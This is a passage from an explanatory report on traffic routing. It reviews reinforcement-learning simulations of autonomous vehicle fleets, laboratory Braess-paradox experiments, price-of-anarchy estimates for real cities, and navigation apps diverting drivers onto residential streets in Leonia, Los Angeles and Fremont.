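The last row shows a rule that involves no learning. Every car takes the route that would be quickest if the roads were empty, which a company could work out from an ordinary map. The rule beat all four algorithms in all three networks. In Saint-Arnoult it cut the cars' average trip by 4 percent, to 3.01 minutes, but the other drivers then averaged 3.25 minutes. The average for everyone stayed at 3.15 minutes, so the rule only moved delay from the cars to the other drivers.

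An algorithm's rank also changes from test to test. QMIX failed on the two-route network but did best in two of the three towns. *RouteRL* (Akman, Psarou and colleagues, 2025), which describes the group's simulation software, reports that IQL did best on a part of Ingolstadt with 100 vehicles, 20 of them learning cars. This evidence is not enough to choose an algorithm for a whole city.

### Six objectives for the same cars

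An operator can also reward its cars for something other than short trips. *Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics* (Akman, Psarou and colleagues, 2025) compares six rewards on the street map of Csömör, a small town in Hungary. The 1,200 simulated drivers travel between two origins and two destinations, with three routes for each trip. The drivers learn for 1,000 days, and then learning cars replace 377 of them, just under a third. Only the cars learn for the next 3,000 days, and the human drivers adapt as well in the final 2,000.

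The table compares travel times at the end with those before the cars arrived, averaged over three runs. A minus sign means shorter trips.

| Objective | What the reward counts | Learning cars | Human drivers | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | The car's own time | −4.6% | +0.7% | −1.0% |
| Collaborative | Half own time, half the average of all learning cars | −4.3% | +0.7% | −0.9% |
| Competitive | Twice own time, minus the human drivers' average | −4.6% | +0.8% | −0.9% |
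| Social | Half own time, half everyone's average | −4.2% | +0.7% | −0.9% |
| Altruistic | Everyone's average | +23.1% | −0.3% | +7.1% |
| Malicious | The human drivers' average, which the cars try to raise | +36.3% | +5.4% | +15.1% |

The first four rows are nearly the same. In each, the cars crowded onto the best routes and pushed some human drivers onto the longest one. The differences between these rows are too small, over three runs, to rank the objectives. A reward meant to hurt human drivers had nearly the same effect on them as one meant to help everyone.

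The selfish cars do not communicate, and each learns only from its own trips. In this report's terms they are independent drivers, whether they belong to one company or to 377. The first row therefore shows the effect of machines choosing routes in place of people. Only the collaborative row comes close to representing a fleet whose cars choose routes that benefit one another.

The altruistic cars made the average trip 7 percent longer, even though they were rewarded for shortening it. They would have done better to keep the routes of the people they replaced. This was a failure of learning and does not show that altruistic routing harms a city. Each car's reward was based on the average trip of all the vehicles that set off within about five minutes of it. One car's route hardly changes that average, and the random choices of the other learning cars hide any effect it has.

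The malicious cars did slow human drivers by 5 percent, but they also made their own passengers' trips a third longer, so a company with paying customers would have little reason to copy them. Some took the longest of three routes because it has priority at the junction before the destination, which left cars on the other routes queuing. Travel-time formulas that treat each road separately would miss this tactic, since it depends on who gives way to whom.

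### Rewards for the delay a car causes

The altruistic cars failed because they could not tell how much of the average they had caused. The group then measured that part directly. After each simulated day, the computer reruns the day with one car removed and every other car on the same route. The difference in the others' travel times is the delay the missing car caused. In one example on the two-route network, removing a car from the road with priority saved a car at the give-way sign 21 seconds.

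The reward then has two parts:

−(own travel time) − β × (delay caused to everyone else),

where β sets how much the delay counts. With β = 0 the car is selfish. With β = 1 the two parts add up to the planner's marginal cost. The total can also be written as everyone's travel time minus what the others would have needed without this car. The second quantity doesn't depend on the car's route, so the best route for the car would then be the one that minimises everyone's total.

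Psarou, Gorczyca and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima*, first tried this on the two-route network, again with 10 learning cars among 22 vehicles. They passed each delay through a function that limits extreme values, and gave the result a very large weight. When the cars were selfish, their trips averaged 62 to 66 seconds and the human drivers' trips 64 to 70. With the new reward, the averages fell to 58 to 59 seconds for the cars and about 51 for the human drivers. The cars also learned within a few hundred days, compared with thousands before.

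On this network, the best pattern for everyone is also an equilibrium, so the new reward only helps the cars find it. No car has to give anything up, whereas in a real town someone usually has to take the slower road.

The researchers also tried Saint-Arnoult, with 111 vehicles, 10 of them learning cars, and only 300 days of training. Six of the ten learning cars had shorter trips than under the selfish reward. But the total travel time of all 111 vehicles fell by only 5 seconds, from 27,494 to 27,489, which is less than the variation between runs. The learning cars together saved 7 seconds, so the 101 human drivers together lost about 2 seconds, which is practically no change.

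A larger test followed. Psarou, Rams and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers*, used Ingolstadt with 1,035 vehicles and Provins with 523. The human drivers learned for 300 days, after which their habits stayed fixed and the cars trained for 10,000. In Ingolstadt, with 40 percent learning cars, travel times changed as follows compared with the time before the cars arrived:

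| Reward | Human drivers | Learning cars | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own time only | +1.66% | −3.74% | −0.50% |
| Delay to others counts too (β = 0.1), for all learning cars | +1.06% | −3.79% | −0.88% |
| The same, for the most influential 40% of the learning cars | +1.25% | −3.78% | −0.76% |
| The same, for the most influential 10% | +1.50% | −3.78% | −0.61% |

The new reward leaves human drivers better off than a selfish fleet does, but their trips are still longer than they were with no learning cars on the road. It removes a little over a third of the loss a selfish fleet causes them, a result well outside the variation between the three runs. Psarou and colleagues also conclude that the cars do better, but that gain is 0.05 percentage points, well within the variation of 0.7. The safer conclusion is that the cars lost nothing. Even this would be useful to a city, which could ask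 an operator for a little consideration for other drivers without delaying the operator's customers.

A larger weight leaves the customers worse off. At β = 0.2, human drivers gained another tenth of a point, but the cars' advantage shrank by 1.3 points and the average for everyone got worse by half a point. At 0.5 in Ingolstadt and 1 in Provins, the total was worse again. This contradicts the arithmetic above, by which β = 1 should be best for the total, probably because the cars do not learn well enough. The delay one car causes is a sum of hundreds of small differences between two simulated days, and giving it more weight makes the reward noisier.

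Running a second simulation for every car also takes a lot of computing, because 414 learning cars over 10,000 days require 4.14 million extra runs. The researchers therefore tried rewarding only the cars whose choice of route made the most difference to the total. Picking the top 40 percent cut the extra runs to about 2.5 million, including those needed to identify the cars. When only the top 10 percent counted the delay to others, their own trips took 0.2 percent longer than before, while the selfish cars around them saved 4.2 percent. A company that sold rides in both kinds of car would soon get complaints from customers in the less selfish ones.

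### Locating a fleet from traffic counts

A city can hold an operator to such a promise only if it knows what the operator's cars are doing. Robotaxis are easy to recognise, but cars that follow a routing service look like any others. In *Detection of coordinated fleet vehicles in route choice urban games*, Jamróz and Kucharski ask whether a city can work out how many of a fleet's cars are on each route if it knows only the total traffic on each route.

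Pigou's roads show how this can work. Suppose the city finds 80 percent of all traffic on the narrow road and knows that a selfish fleet controls 40 percent of all traffic. The narrow road takes 0.8 hours and the wide one takes 1 hour. The fleet equalises its marginal costs on the two roads, so 0.8 plus the fleet's traffic on the narrow road must equal 1. The fleet therefore has 20 percent of all traffic on the narrow road and 20 percent on the wide one.

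Jamróz and Kucharski prove that there is never more than one answer if the fleet gives more weight to its own travel time than to other people's, and if travel times respond to traffic in the ordinary way. The result holds for selfish, competitive and malicious fleets but fails for social and altruistic ones. Suppose a fleet with 60 percent of the traffic on Pigou's roads minimises everyone's travel time. It will divide its cars so that total traffic is split evenly between the two roads. The count is then half and half whether the other drivers are all on the narrow road or all on the wide one, so it can't be used to work out where the fleet is. Jamróz and Kucharski point out that a city has less need to find a fleet of this kind.

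To use the method, the city must know the cost functions, the fleet's size and its objective in advance, and a wrong guess about the objective gives a wrong answer. If the 40 percent fleet in the first example also aimed to delay outsiders, and weighted their delay half as much as its own time, the same count would mean that all its cars were on the narrow road. The theorem also assumes that the fleet sees where everyone else is going before it sends out its cars. Although the method is called detection, it only locates a fleet whose existence and motives the city already knows.

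### No simulation yet of rival fleets learning routes

None of these simulations includes more than one company. Akman and colleagues list this as a limitation of their benchmark, since several competing providers are just as possible as a single fleet. The simulation in the previous section had two rival operators, but they routed vehicles by fixed rules instead of learning by trial. There appears to be no published simulation in which two or more fleets learn their routes against one another.

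The nearest match is *Competitive Multi-Operator Reinforcement Learning for Joint Pricing and Fleet Rebalancing* (2026), though its operators do not choose which streets their cars take. Two robotaxi operators learn at the same time, each to raise its own profit. At every step, each operator sets its fares for each part of the city and decides how to spread out its idle cars. Passengers then choose an operator partly by price and wait in a queue, and the empty cars move to their new places.

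It is hard to guess what rivalry over routes would add. Two companies that each train their cars together might be easier to learn against than hundreds of separate cars, because only two opponents would be changing. But the companies might also keep switching roads in response to each other, as the operators that wanted market share had reason to do. The theory of fleets describes the patterns that two operators could settle into, but the two-route experiment shows that learners can fail to reach a pattern that clearly exists.

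### Simulated drivers and small towns

Nearly all the evidence in this section comes from one research group, using related software and similar simulated human drivers. These simulated drivers are less capable than real ones in ways that make the learning cars look better.

In Csömör, drivers choose partly at random, with better odds for quicker routes. If the model counts time in minutes, as the paper's list of routes does, a typical driver on empty roads would choose a 3.2-minute route over a 1.4-minute one about one time in five. A car that reliably picks the quick route gains from that alone. In the benchmark, drivers always take the route they believe is quickest, but update their estimate for a route only when they use it. One bad morning early on can therefore put them off a good route for a long time. This may be why a rule that uses only the map did better than the drivers.

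The learning cars also know which routes earlier vehicles took that morning, while the human drivers know only their own past trips. That was a reasonable assumption before navigation apps. Today many drivers would see the same traffic as the cars and respond within minutes, so the cars would lose part of their advantage.

This helps to explain why the simulations conflict with the theory, in which independent drivers on parallel roads do at least as well as any fleet. Most successful learning cars here beat the human drivers. The theorem assumes that independent drivers always find the quickest road, but the simulated ones don't. The extra delay to human drivers is harder to dismiss, because in Csömör it persisted after they had 2,000 days to adapt.

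The effects are also small in absolute terms. A loss of 1.66 percent on a trip of about four minutes is four seconds. It is unknown whether the loss would be longer on a congested 40-minute commute, because the networks carry at most 1,200 vehicles for an hour or less. The simulated fleets are large, though, and make up a third or more of all traffic in most tests. In a Manhattan example by Akman and colleagues, the autonomous cars' advantage over human drivers shrank when their share rose from 12.5 to 20 percent, and no robotaxi company has a share near either figure.

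The simulations are most useful for finding effects that formulas leave out, such as queues at a give-way sign, cars that never settle on a route, and rewards that fail to produce the intended behaviour. They are much less reliable for forecasting how many minutes are lost. They also measure travel time, speed and distance, so traffic that moved onto a residential street would appear only as a faster or slower trip.

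## Experiments with people and measurements on real road networks

Economists have paid volunteers to choose routes on small networks in the laboratory. The volunteers mostly behave like the independent drivers in the theory, even when this costs them money. Real cities are harder to test. Researchers can measure travel times, but nobody has observed a city at its system optimum, so an estimate of the price of anarchy is only as reliable as the method used to calculate that optimum.

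### Eighteen students and a free shortcut

*Choice of routes in congested traffic networks* (Rapoport, Kugler and colleagues, 2009) reports an experiment on Braess's network. On two of its roads, each driver's cost is 10 units times the number of drivers on that road, and on the other two it is always 210. With 18 drivers, each trip costs 300 units without the shortcut and 360 once all of them take it. Participants played 40 rounds without the shortcut and 40 with it, and it made no difference which came first. They gradually switched to the shortcut. Rapoport and colleagues conclude that experience does not weaken Braess's paradox, since players settled on the equilibrium routes while their earnings fell sharply.

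When a network has only two routes that mirror each other, players can almost see the answer from the map, so Gisches and Rapoport (2010), in *Degrading network capacity may improve performance*, used a larger network, in effect two Braess networks side by side. It has four routes, and two free links create two more. At equilibrium, a trip costs 190 units without the links. With them, every driver uses one link or the other, and a trip costs 240.

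The researchers divided 180 students at the University of Arizona into ten groups of 18. Each group played 60 rounds with the links and then 60 without. In every round, each student received 290 units minus the cost of the trip. At the end, they drew 12 rounds at random, six of each kind, and paid a dollar for every 60 units earned in them. The average student earned $15.57, plus $5 for turning up, in about 100 minutes.

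After each round, half of the groups saw how many people had taken each road. Students in the other groups saw only how many had taken the same route as they had and what they had earned.

| | Saw everyone's routes | Saw only their own | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students using a new link, all 60 rounds | 78% | 73% | 100% |
| Students using a new link, last ten rounds | 88% | 83% | 100% |
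| Units earned per round with the links, all 60 rounds | 56.6 | 62.9 | 50 |
| Units earned per round with the links, last ten rounds | 54.4 | 55.4 | 50 |
| Units earned per round without the links, last ten rounds | 90.6 | 95.2 | 100 |

In the groups that saw everything, about half of the students took a new link in the first round and 87 percent did in the sixtieth. Trips cost 18 to 20 percent more in the last ten rounds with the links than in the last ten without them. Earnings were about 40 percent lower, largely because each student earned a fixed sum minus the cost of the trip, so a moderate rise in cost took away a large part of the pay.

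Students who saw everyone's routes moved to the links sooner and earned less as a result. Students with less information earned 11 percent more over the 60 rounds with the links, though the difference had almost disappeared by the end. The experiment suggests that information about roads drivers are not on, which navigation apps also provide, can bring about a bad equilibrium sooner without making it worse.

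Full information should also have helped the groups keep a truce, as operators can on Pigou's roads, but the students didn't manage it. A few kept to the old routes until the end, and Gisches and Rapoport wonder whether they were signalling to the others to follow. But each group had 18 people, who could not talk to one another. Three or four companies that watch one another's cars for years would find a truce easier to keep.

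### Steady averages and restless drivers

Morgan, Orzen and Sefton (2007), in *Network Architecture and Traffic Flows*, tested a second paradox alongside Braess's. Suppose Pigou's roads carry twice the usual traffic, so that half of the drivers are on each road and every trip takes an hour. If the city widens the narrow road by half, trips there drop to 40 minutes, but drivers switch from the other road until the narrow road takes an hour again and nobody has gained. Participants in the experiment also switched routes, which reduced the gains from the improvement and, in the Braess networks, made the losses worse. Total traffic on each route came close to equilibrium in both cases, with some systematic deviations. Gisches and Rapoport describe the study's support for the Braess paradox as statistically significant but weaker than in the original experiment.

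Individual players' choices settle much less than the averages do. In one typical group in Arizona, one student took the same route in all 60 rounds of each game, while four others switched almost every time. *Investigating and modeling day-to-day route choices based on laboratory experiments* (2023) describes 312 participants in 17 groups who chose between two or three routes for 75 to 110 rounds, with full information after each one. The traffic on each route never stopped fluctuating. Several simulations of learning cars fix the human drivers' habits while the cars train, but training would be harder if people kept switching routes.

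The stakes in these experiments are tiny. At the equilibrium in Arizona, a student who went back to an old route alone paid 10 units more, which is 17 cents if the round counted and less than 2 cents on average. Most students followed the incentive anyway, so people with more to lose might follow it more closely. However, Bittihn and Schadschneider point out that laboratory participants aim only for a short trip because the experimenter has set that goal, and it is less clear what real drivers want. A commuter may prefer a familiar road or one that passes a shop. The students also knew every cost function and made 60 trips in less than an hour.

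Each participant in these experiments drove one car. The experiments therefore support the theory of independent drivers and leave the theory of fleets untested.

### Estimates of the price of anarchy

*The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks* (Youn, Gastner and Jeong, 2007), the earliest of the city estimates, uses real maps but no measured traffic. It takes the main roads of Boston, London and New York from Google Maps, with their lengths and numbers of lanes. It assumes a capacity of 2,000 cars an hour per lane and a travel time that rises with the tenth power of traffic. Under that formula, a road at capacity takes a fifth longer to drive than an empty one, and a road 20 percent over capacity takes more than twice as long. For each city, the paper computes the user equilibrium and the system optimum with all traffic going from one place to another, in Boston from Harvard Square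 to Boston Common.

The ratio peaks at 1.30 in Boston, when traffic reaches 10,000 vehicles an hour. It peaks at 1.28 in New York and 1.24 in London. All three peaks are far below 3.51, the worst case for tenth-degree functions. A real city has thousands of different trips at once, and these figures don't measure the effect of mixing them.

Zhang, Pourazarm and colleagues gave the same title, *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks*, to a 2016 study of the highways of eastern Massachusetts that does start from measurements. They had the average speed on 13,000 stretches of road for every minute of 2012, but no counts of cars and no record of where anyone was going. They filled the gaps in four steps:

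1. They turned each speed into an amount of traffic, with a standard formula that links the two.
2. From the traffic on each road, they estimated how many people travel between each pair of places.
3. They searched for the cost function under which the traffic they had inferred comes closest to a user equilibrium.
4. With that cost function and those trips, they computed the system optimum and compared its total travel time with that of the inferred traffic.

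For evening rush hours in April 2012, the average ratio was about 1.5. On a network of 22 junctions, it was close to 1 on some days and above 2.2 on others.

The figure of 1.5 looks too high for several reasons. The researchers call their results estimates and list the speed formula among the weak points. The last step compares inferred traffic with an optimum for estimated trips, so if the estimate misses a tenth of the trips, the optimum carries a tenth less traffic and the difference is counted as waste. The daily ratios for the 22 junctions also show no clear relation to those for a larger network that contains them. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the extra routes in the larger network, but noisy estimates would produce the same pattern.

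*Wardropian Cycles make traffic assignment both optimal and fair* (2025) later reached a similar result on five standard test networks (Anaheim, Barcelona, part of Berlin, Sioux Falls and eastern Massachusetts), where the user equilibrium was only 1 to 4 percent slower than the optimum. Sioux Falls had the largest gap, which agrees with Battifarano and Qian's 3.8 percent for that network. This method computes both patterns from the same trips and cost functions, so errors in the trips cannot be mistaken for waste. But it leaves out any waste from drivers who are not at equilibrium, which measured traffic would include. The two studies of Massachusetts may also assume different amounts of traffic. Even so, the difference between 4 percent and 50 percent is too large for bad route choice alone to explain.

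Over 50,000 pupils in Singapore wore a sensor for a week in 2015 or 2016 that logged their position every 13 seconds. *How bad is selfish routing in practice?* (Monnot, Benita and Piliouras, 2017) compared the recorded duration of morning trips to school with the time Google Directions gave for the best route. The pupils' total was 1.11 times Google's total for heavy traffic and 1.22 times its total for light traffic. The ratio was about 1 for public transport, but for pupils who went by car it was 1.40 against heavy traffic and 1.94 against light.

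Monnot and colleagues present these figures as lower and upper bounds on the price of anarchy, but the lower figure does not work as a bound. At a user equilibrium every driver is on the fastest route, so recorded times would match Google's times for the same traffic and the ratio would be 1, however wasteful the equilibrium was. The comparison with heavy traffic measures how much longer people's trips took than their own best routes would have. The upper figure is more useful, because no routing plan could get the cars to school much faster than they would travel on nearly empty roads.

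The pupils' trips also test the equilibrium assumption. Of those who always used the same means of transport, about 94 percent took the same route every day. Yet among pupils who left the same neighbourhood for the same school at about the same time, by the same means, the others typically took 4 minutes 40 seconds longer than the fastest, leaving out the slowest 5 percent, whose times may be sensor errors. So people settle on a route, but it is often not the quickest one. An app could help such commuters without coordinating their routes.

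| Place | What stands for actual traffic | What stands for the optimum | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston, London, New York (Youn and colleagues) | Computed equilibrium, one trip per city | Computed optimum | At most 1.30, 1.24 and 1.28 |
| Eastern Massachusetts (Zhang and colleagues) | Traffic inferred from speeds | Computed optimum for estimated trips | About 1.5 on average |
| Singapore (Monnot and colleagues) | Recorded school trips | Google's time for the best route | 1.11 to 1.22; by car 1.40 to 1.94 |
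| Five test networks (*Wardropian Cycles*) | Computed equilibrium | Computed optimum | 1.01 to 1.04 |

Other studies estimate larger possible gains than the one in the last row. In *Understanding congested travel in urban areas*, Çolak, Lima and González estimated traffic in five cities from mobile phone records and found that drivers could save a lot of time with only a moderate regard for the common good. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) reports that such routing could save up to 30 percent of the time lost in congestion, or one to three minutes a trip. On a half-hour drive with ten minutes of congestion, 30 percent would be three minutes, or a tenth of the trip. A project summary on CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, puts the possible saving at 10 to 30 percent of total travel time. Only the Massachusetts estimate and the peak-hour figures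 for single trips would support that range.

### Why real networks stay below the worst case

In the theory's worst cases, one road takes no time when empty, which makes the other infinitely long by comparison. Benita, Bilò and colleagues (2020) reused the Singapore data in *Data-Driven Models of Selfish Routing* to study how long a route people will consider. For nearly 80 percent of commuters, the chosen route would take less than twice as long as the quickest one if both were empty.

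They then recalculated the worst case for drivers who ignore anything longer. For fourth-degree cost functions, the kind that traffic engineers use, it falls from 2.15 to 1.70 on networks in general and to 1.37 on parallel roads. If drivers consider only routes up to one and a half times as long, the figures are 1.52 and 1.22. These are worst cases, so a real network can be well below them. Roughgarden proved that two parallel roads are as bad as any network, but when drivers ignore long detours, networks whose routes share roads can be worse.

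The loss is also largest at moderate traffic, and Youn and colleagues' city figures are for the traffic level where the loss peaks. An average over a whole day or many trips would be lower.

### Three closures that seemed to help

If the Braess paradox occurs in real cities, closing the right road should shorten trips. Youn and colleagues looked for such roads by closing each road in turn on their maps. They found six among 246 in Boston, seven among 217 in London and twelve among 319 in New York, about 3 percent overall. The list might change with a different start and destination. Because such roads are rare on these maps, a claim that a particular closure shortened trips needs good evidence.

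A road closure demonstrates the paradox only if the same people make the same trips and arrive sooner. Traffic can also speed up because some people take the train, travel at another hour or stay at home. To tell these explanations apart, a city would have to count trips as well as time them. The three famous cases do not meet this standard.

- **Stuttgart.** The Virtual Center for Supernetworks' *The Braess Paradox*, a university web page, says that a new road there made traffic worse until the city tore it up. The older account that Gisches and Rapoport trace is milder. In 1970 the researcher J. D. Murchland passed on a remark by Walter Knödel that major road improvements in the city centre had failed to bring the expected benefits. That is hearsay about a disappointment, and new roads also disappoint when they attract new traffic.
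- **New York.** The city closed 42nd Street for Earth Day in April 1990, and the *New York Times* reported that the expected jam did not happen. Earth Day fell on a Sunday that year, and the city had announced the closure in advance. A single quiet day is as easy to explain by drivers who stayed away.
- **Seoul.** Between 2003 and 2005 the city demolished an elevated motorway through its centre and restored the Cheonggyecheon stream beneath it. It also reorganised its bus network in 2004. If traffic moved better afterwards, some former drivers may have been on the bus, and travel times alone can't separate that from the Braess effect.

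Gisches and Rapoport call the evidence from real roads mostly anecdotal. They also cite a 1981 study that found examples of the paradox in a model of Winnipeg's road network. Researchers have opened a link, kept the number of drivers fixed and seen everyone's trip get longer only in the laboratory.

### Steering drivers off their fastest route

Any system that asks drivers to give up their fastest route needs enough of them to agree. *Evaluation results of the Amsterdam, Netherlands, practical trial* reports that drivers followed half of the route advice they received during a trip, which the evaluators considered high compared with roadside signs. The trial had thousands of users, but too few for any effect on traffic to show up, and the large reduction in delay that the evaluators report comes from a traffic model. *Exploratory Analysis of Traveller's Compliance with Smartphone Personal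 Route Advice*, which covers a trial app in Amsterdam called Superroute, also reports compliance of around 50 percent and finds that drivers often prefer their habits to the advice. This advice was personal, and drivers who know that a detour is for other people's benefit may well follow it less often.

A pilot that began in the same region in December 2019 offered drivers alternative routes before jams formed, whereas ordinary apps react to existing jams. TomTom and two smaller companies provided the service, and they too had to look for volunteers to test it, according to Connected Automated Driving's *European project ‘SOCRATES 2.0’ launched pilot site with improved navigation service* (2020).

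*The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026) describes a six-month experiment in ten large American cities, which Google ran without recruiting volunteers by changing the recommendations in an app that people already used. In each city the team picked about 100 stretches of road that were regularly congested. Every other day, Google Maps treated these stretches as slower than they were, so that it preferred other routes with similar travel times on similar kinds of road. On the days between, it worked normally. Because a week has an odd number of days, each weekday was tested both with and without the change.

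Google Maps recommended a different route on under 2 percent of trips. On the chosen stretches, speeds rose by about 2 percent and fuel consumption per mile fell by 0.5 to 1 percent. Across all the affected roads, including those that took the extra cars, speeds rose by about 0.35 percent, and by 0.5 percent at rush hour. A 0.35 percent increase saves about six seconds on a half-hour drive. Drivers who don't use Google Maps gained too, since they were on the same roads. Arora and Kreidieh do not report what share of drivers followed the new recommendation or how much time, if any, the diverted drivers lost.

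The theory of fleets predicts a smaller gain than this, because independent drivers should fill the space that a small group leaves. The experiment's design may explain the difference. Commuters who don't use the app would need some time to notice that a road had become quicker, and the road went back to normal every second day. Google's users would have seen the change at once, but they were also directed away from the road. If the change were permanent, some of the gain might disappear as other drivers adapted.

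The experiment was also unusual because Google tried to speed up traffic for everyone. In the terms of the theory, that makes it a planner, although it controlled only a few trips. It was not using those routes to compete for customers, and the effect on any one driver was probably too small to notice. A company that diverted its customers further, or a robotaxi operator that paid for the extra minutes, would have more reason to stop diverting them.

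In Atlanta, the diverted traffic moved from the central highway to many roads around the edge of the city. Each of these roads received a small increase, and Arora and Kreidieh report that speeds there held up. They measured speed and fuel, but not how the extra cars affected people who live beside those roads. *OptiRoutS* (2024), a tool built by the Belgian research institute imec, includes some of these effects. It compares the fastest route with a more considerate one and puts a price on travel time, noise, emissions and safety. Most of the saving came from less congestion, followed by lower noise and emissions. The comparison is a calculation and was not tested with drivers on the road.

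## Observations of navigation apps on residential streets

Google moved drivers only between similar kinds of road in its ten-city experiment. But navigation apps normally offer each driver the fastest route they can find, which may pass a school or houses.

### How a four-minute saving fills a street

Google works out the current speed on each road from the positions of phones running Google Maps. Its software combines these speeds with past traffic patterns to predict how long each road will take, according to Google product manager Lau (2020) in *Google Maps 101*. Google tells developers that it relies mostly on live speeds for short routes and more on past patterns for the distant parts of long routes. A search then adds up the predicted times and picks a route. Metz (2022), in *The impact of digital navigation on travel behaviour*, cites informal reports that most systems use Dijkstra's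 algorithm, which keeps extending the quickest route found so far until it reaches the destination.

When a motorway jams, a street beside it can become faster, and a navigation app shows the same time saving to everyone who sets out in the next few minutes. In a test reported in ABC7 News' *Bay Area transportation experts say apps may make traffic worse*, Google Maps offered commuters in Fremont, in Silicon Valley, a 28-minute route through the city instead of 32 minutes on the freeway.

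The time saved by leaving the freeway shrinks as more drivers do it. If every 100 cars an hour that leave add a minute to the route through the city and take six seconds off the freeway route, drivers keep leaving until both routes take about 31.6 minutes. By then about 360 extra cars an hour are passing through the city, one every ten seconds. The first driver to leave the freeway saved four minutes, but now every driver saves 22 seconds, including those who stayed on the freeway.

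*Integrating ethical, societal and environmental issues into algorithm design courses* (2025) points out that an app needs many users on the road to measure speeds. An app that can find a good shortcut therefore usually has enough users to fill it. These users also tend to use the app on the same days. In *Exploring Factors that Influence Connected Drivers to (Not) Use or Follow Recommended* (2019), a small study of commuters, drivers used Waze mainly when they had previously run into congestion on their usual route.

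### What the search weighs

Waze publishes a list of the factors that rank its routes, in order of importance, in Waze's *How search results work*:

1. legal restrictions on a road or area
2. the user's preferences, such as avoiding tolls
3. the type of road
4. the estimated time of arrival
5. the length of the route and the number of segments in it

Google considers predicted traffic, the road surface, and how large and direct a road is. Lau says it prefers large roads because driving on a highway is often more efficient than taking a smaller road with many stops. Neither these factors nor Lau's explanation includes noise, children on the pavement or the amount of traffic a street was built for.

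Waze can direct drivers away from a road even when it is open and quick. According to Wazeopedia, the handbook for Waze's map editors, the server adds time to some routes when comparing them, so Waze may recommend a slower route over the fastest one. Drivers don't see the added time, which ranges from seconds to hours, and Waze keeps the values secret.

Adding a fixed number of minutes to the route through the city works best on ordinary days. In the example above, two extra minutes would halve the diverted traffic to about 180 cars an hour, and four would stop it. But if an accident lengthened the freeway trip to 45 minutes, nearly 1,200 cars an hour would still divert with the four extra minutes, compared with about 1,550 without them.

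Waze's choice of route also depends on road type. A reply on Waze's forum, *Best way to report Navs choosing unsuitable route?*, explains that residential streets get the lowest type, "street", and that editors have no other way to keep legal traffic off them. According to Waze's *Routing server*, on long trips the app strongly favoured larger roads more than 10 kilometres from both ends of the route, at least in 2011. If it still does, this gives some protection to a quiet lane halfway along a long drive, but not to a street near a city's bridges or offices. It may not protect a village's main road either, because editors often give such roads a higher type.

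### Leonia, New Jersey

Leonia has about 9,200 residents and lies beside Interstate 95, roughly two and a half miles from the George Washington Bridge into New York. WNYC's *New Jersey Suburb Closes Roads to Out-of-Towners* (2018) reports that drivers had used the town as a detour for decades before navigation apps.

The best-known traffic figures come from the mayor, Judah Zeigler. BTPM's *New Jersey Town Restricts Streets From Commuters To Stop Waze Traffic Nightmare* (2018) reports that rush-hour traffic entering the town used to be about 4,000 cars and tripled almost overnight. But Zeigler gave the figure of 12,000 for days when traffic backs up at the bridge, so the two numbers may compare a normal day with a bad one rather than traffic before and after the apps. KSL's *Town beset by traffic via navigation apps closes off streets* reports that the police chief, Thomas Rowe, cited studies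 in which more than 2,000 vehicles often came through from just one of the three motorway exits. Neither official gave a count from before the apps.

Commuters who knew the area already cut through Leonia when the bridge backed up. According to CBS News' *Communities fight back against congestion-causing traffic apps*, navigation apps also sent drivers down narrow residential streets once the main streets were full. Traffic on these residential streets is the part of the problem that the apps most plausibly changed, and one resident told reporters that she sometimes needed 10 or 15 minutes to get out of her driveway. In January 2018 the town closed 60 side streets to outsiders at rush hour.

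### The Los Angeles hills

Sherman Oaks lies on the hills beside the 405, one of the most congested freeways in the United States. On a Monday morning, more than two dozen cars waiting at a red light there blocked over a dozen driveways, and more than 150 cars passed in less than an hour, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California Commute* (2015). Residents blamed navigation apps, but nobody had a count from an earlier year for comparison.

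A single lane can carry several times 150 cars an hour. The trouble came from the traffic light, which turned a modest number of cars into a long queue. Drivers could spread out in a neighbourhood with a street grid, but only a few roads cross these hills. A daily car count would therefore understate the disruption to residents. One resident told reporters for WFAE's *The Road Less Traveled?* (2016) that he moved his car from his garage to the street at 6 a.m. to avoid being trapped.

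Complaints also came from outside the wealthy hillside neighborhoods. In Boyle Heights, a resident noticed lines of expensive cars passing a public housing project and a primary school, and suspected that apps were sending them around a jam on the 5 freeway.

The city's transport department receives hundreds of traffic complaints a year and could not say how many involved Waze. It told the Los Angeles Times that nobody could trace a rise in traffic to a single cause, and that population and economic growth had made traffic worse everywhere. Drivers had also been cutting through residential streets for years. A Lyft driver told WFAE that he had long used back roads to avoid the 405 and now turned to Waze when his old shortcuts were full.

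Residents of Baxter Street, one of the steepest streets in Los Angeles, blamed Google Maps and Waze for more cars and more crashes (Segarra, 2018, *Navigation Apps Lead to String of Crashes on One of L.A.'s Steepest*). One told ABC13 that a car ended up in his front yard "like every week". The street's slope and slippery surface caused many of these crashes, so the apps' part in them depends on how many of the drivers would have come anyway. To find out, the city would need crash records from before the apps spread and from similar streets that the apps don't send drivers down, and press reports include neither.

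### Fremont, California

Fremont lies between Silicon Valley's jobs and the cheaper homes to the east, and Interstate 680 carries commuters past it. According to the City of Fremont, about 40 percent of the cars on Mission Boulevard, in the Mission San Jose district, are only passing through. Mission Boulevard is a main road, so the figure is weak evidence about traffic on the streets behind it. There is also no earlier figure for comparison, so it doesn't show whether the share has changed.

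Fremont has better evidence than Leonia or Los Angeles about what routes the apps recommend, because a city engineer, Noe Veloso, monitors the apps at rush hour. Veloso has seen Waze direct drivers off the freeway and past a high school at three in the afternoon, when pupils were leaving. This shows that an app offered the route on a given day, but not how many drivers took it or would have found it themselves.

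In the same period, Silicon Valley was adding 50,000 jobs a year but only 5,000 homes, according to the city of Fremont, so more people had to drive past Fremont to get home. Government Technology reported that significant gridlock on local streets had begun about two or three years earlier, as apps sent commuters off the freeways. The city's publications list the apps as one cause among several. Crowded freeways give drivers a reason to leave them, and the apps show them how. Because the two causes reinforce each other, an estimate of either one's share would depend on which was counted first.

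### French towns

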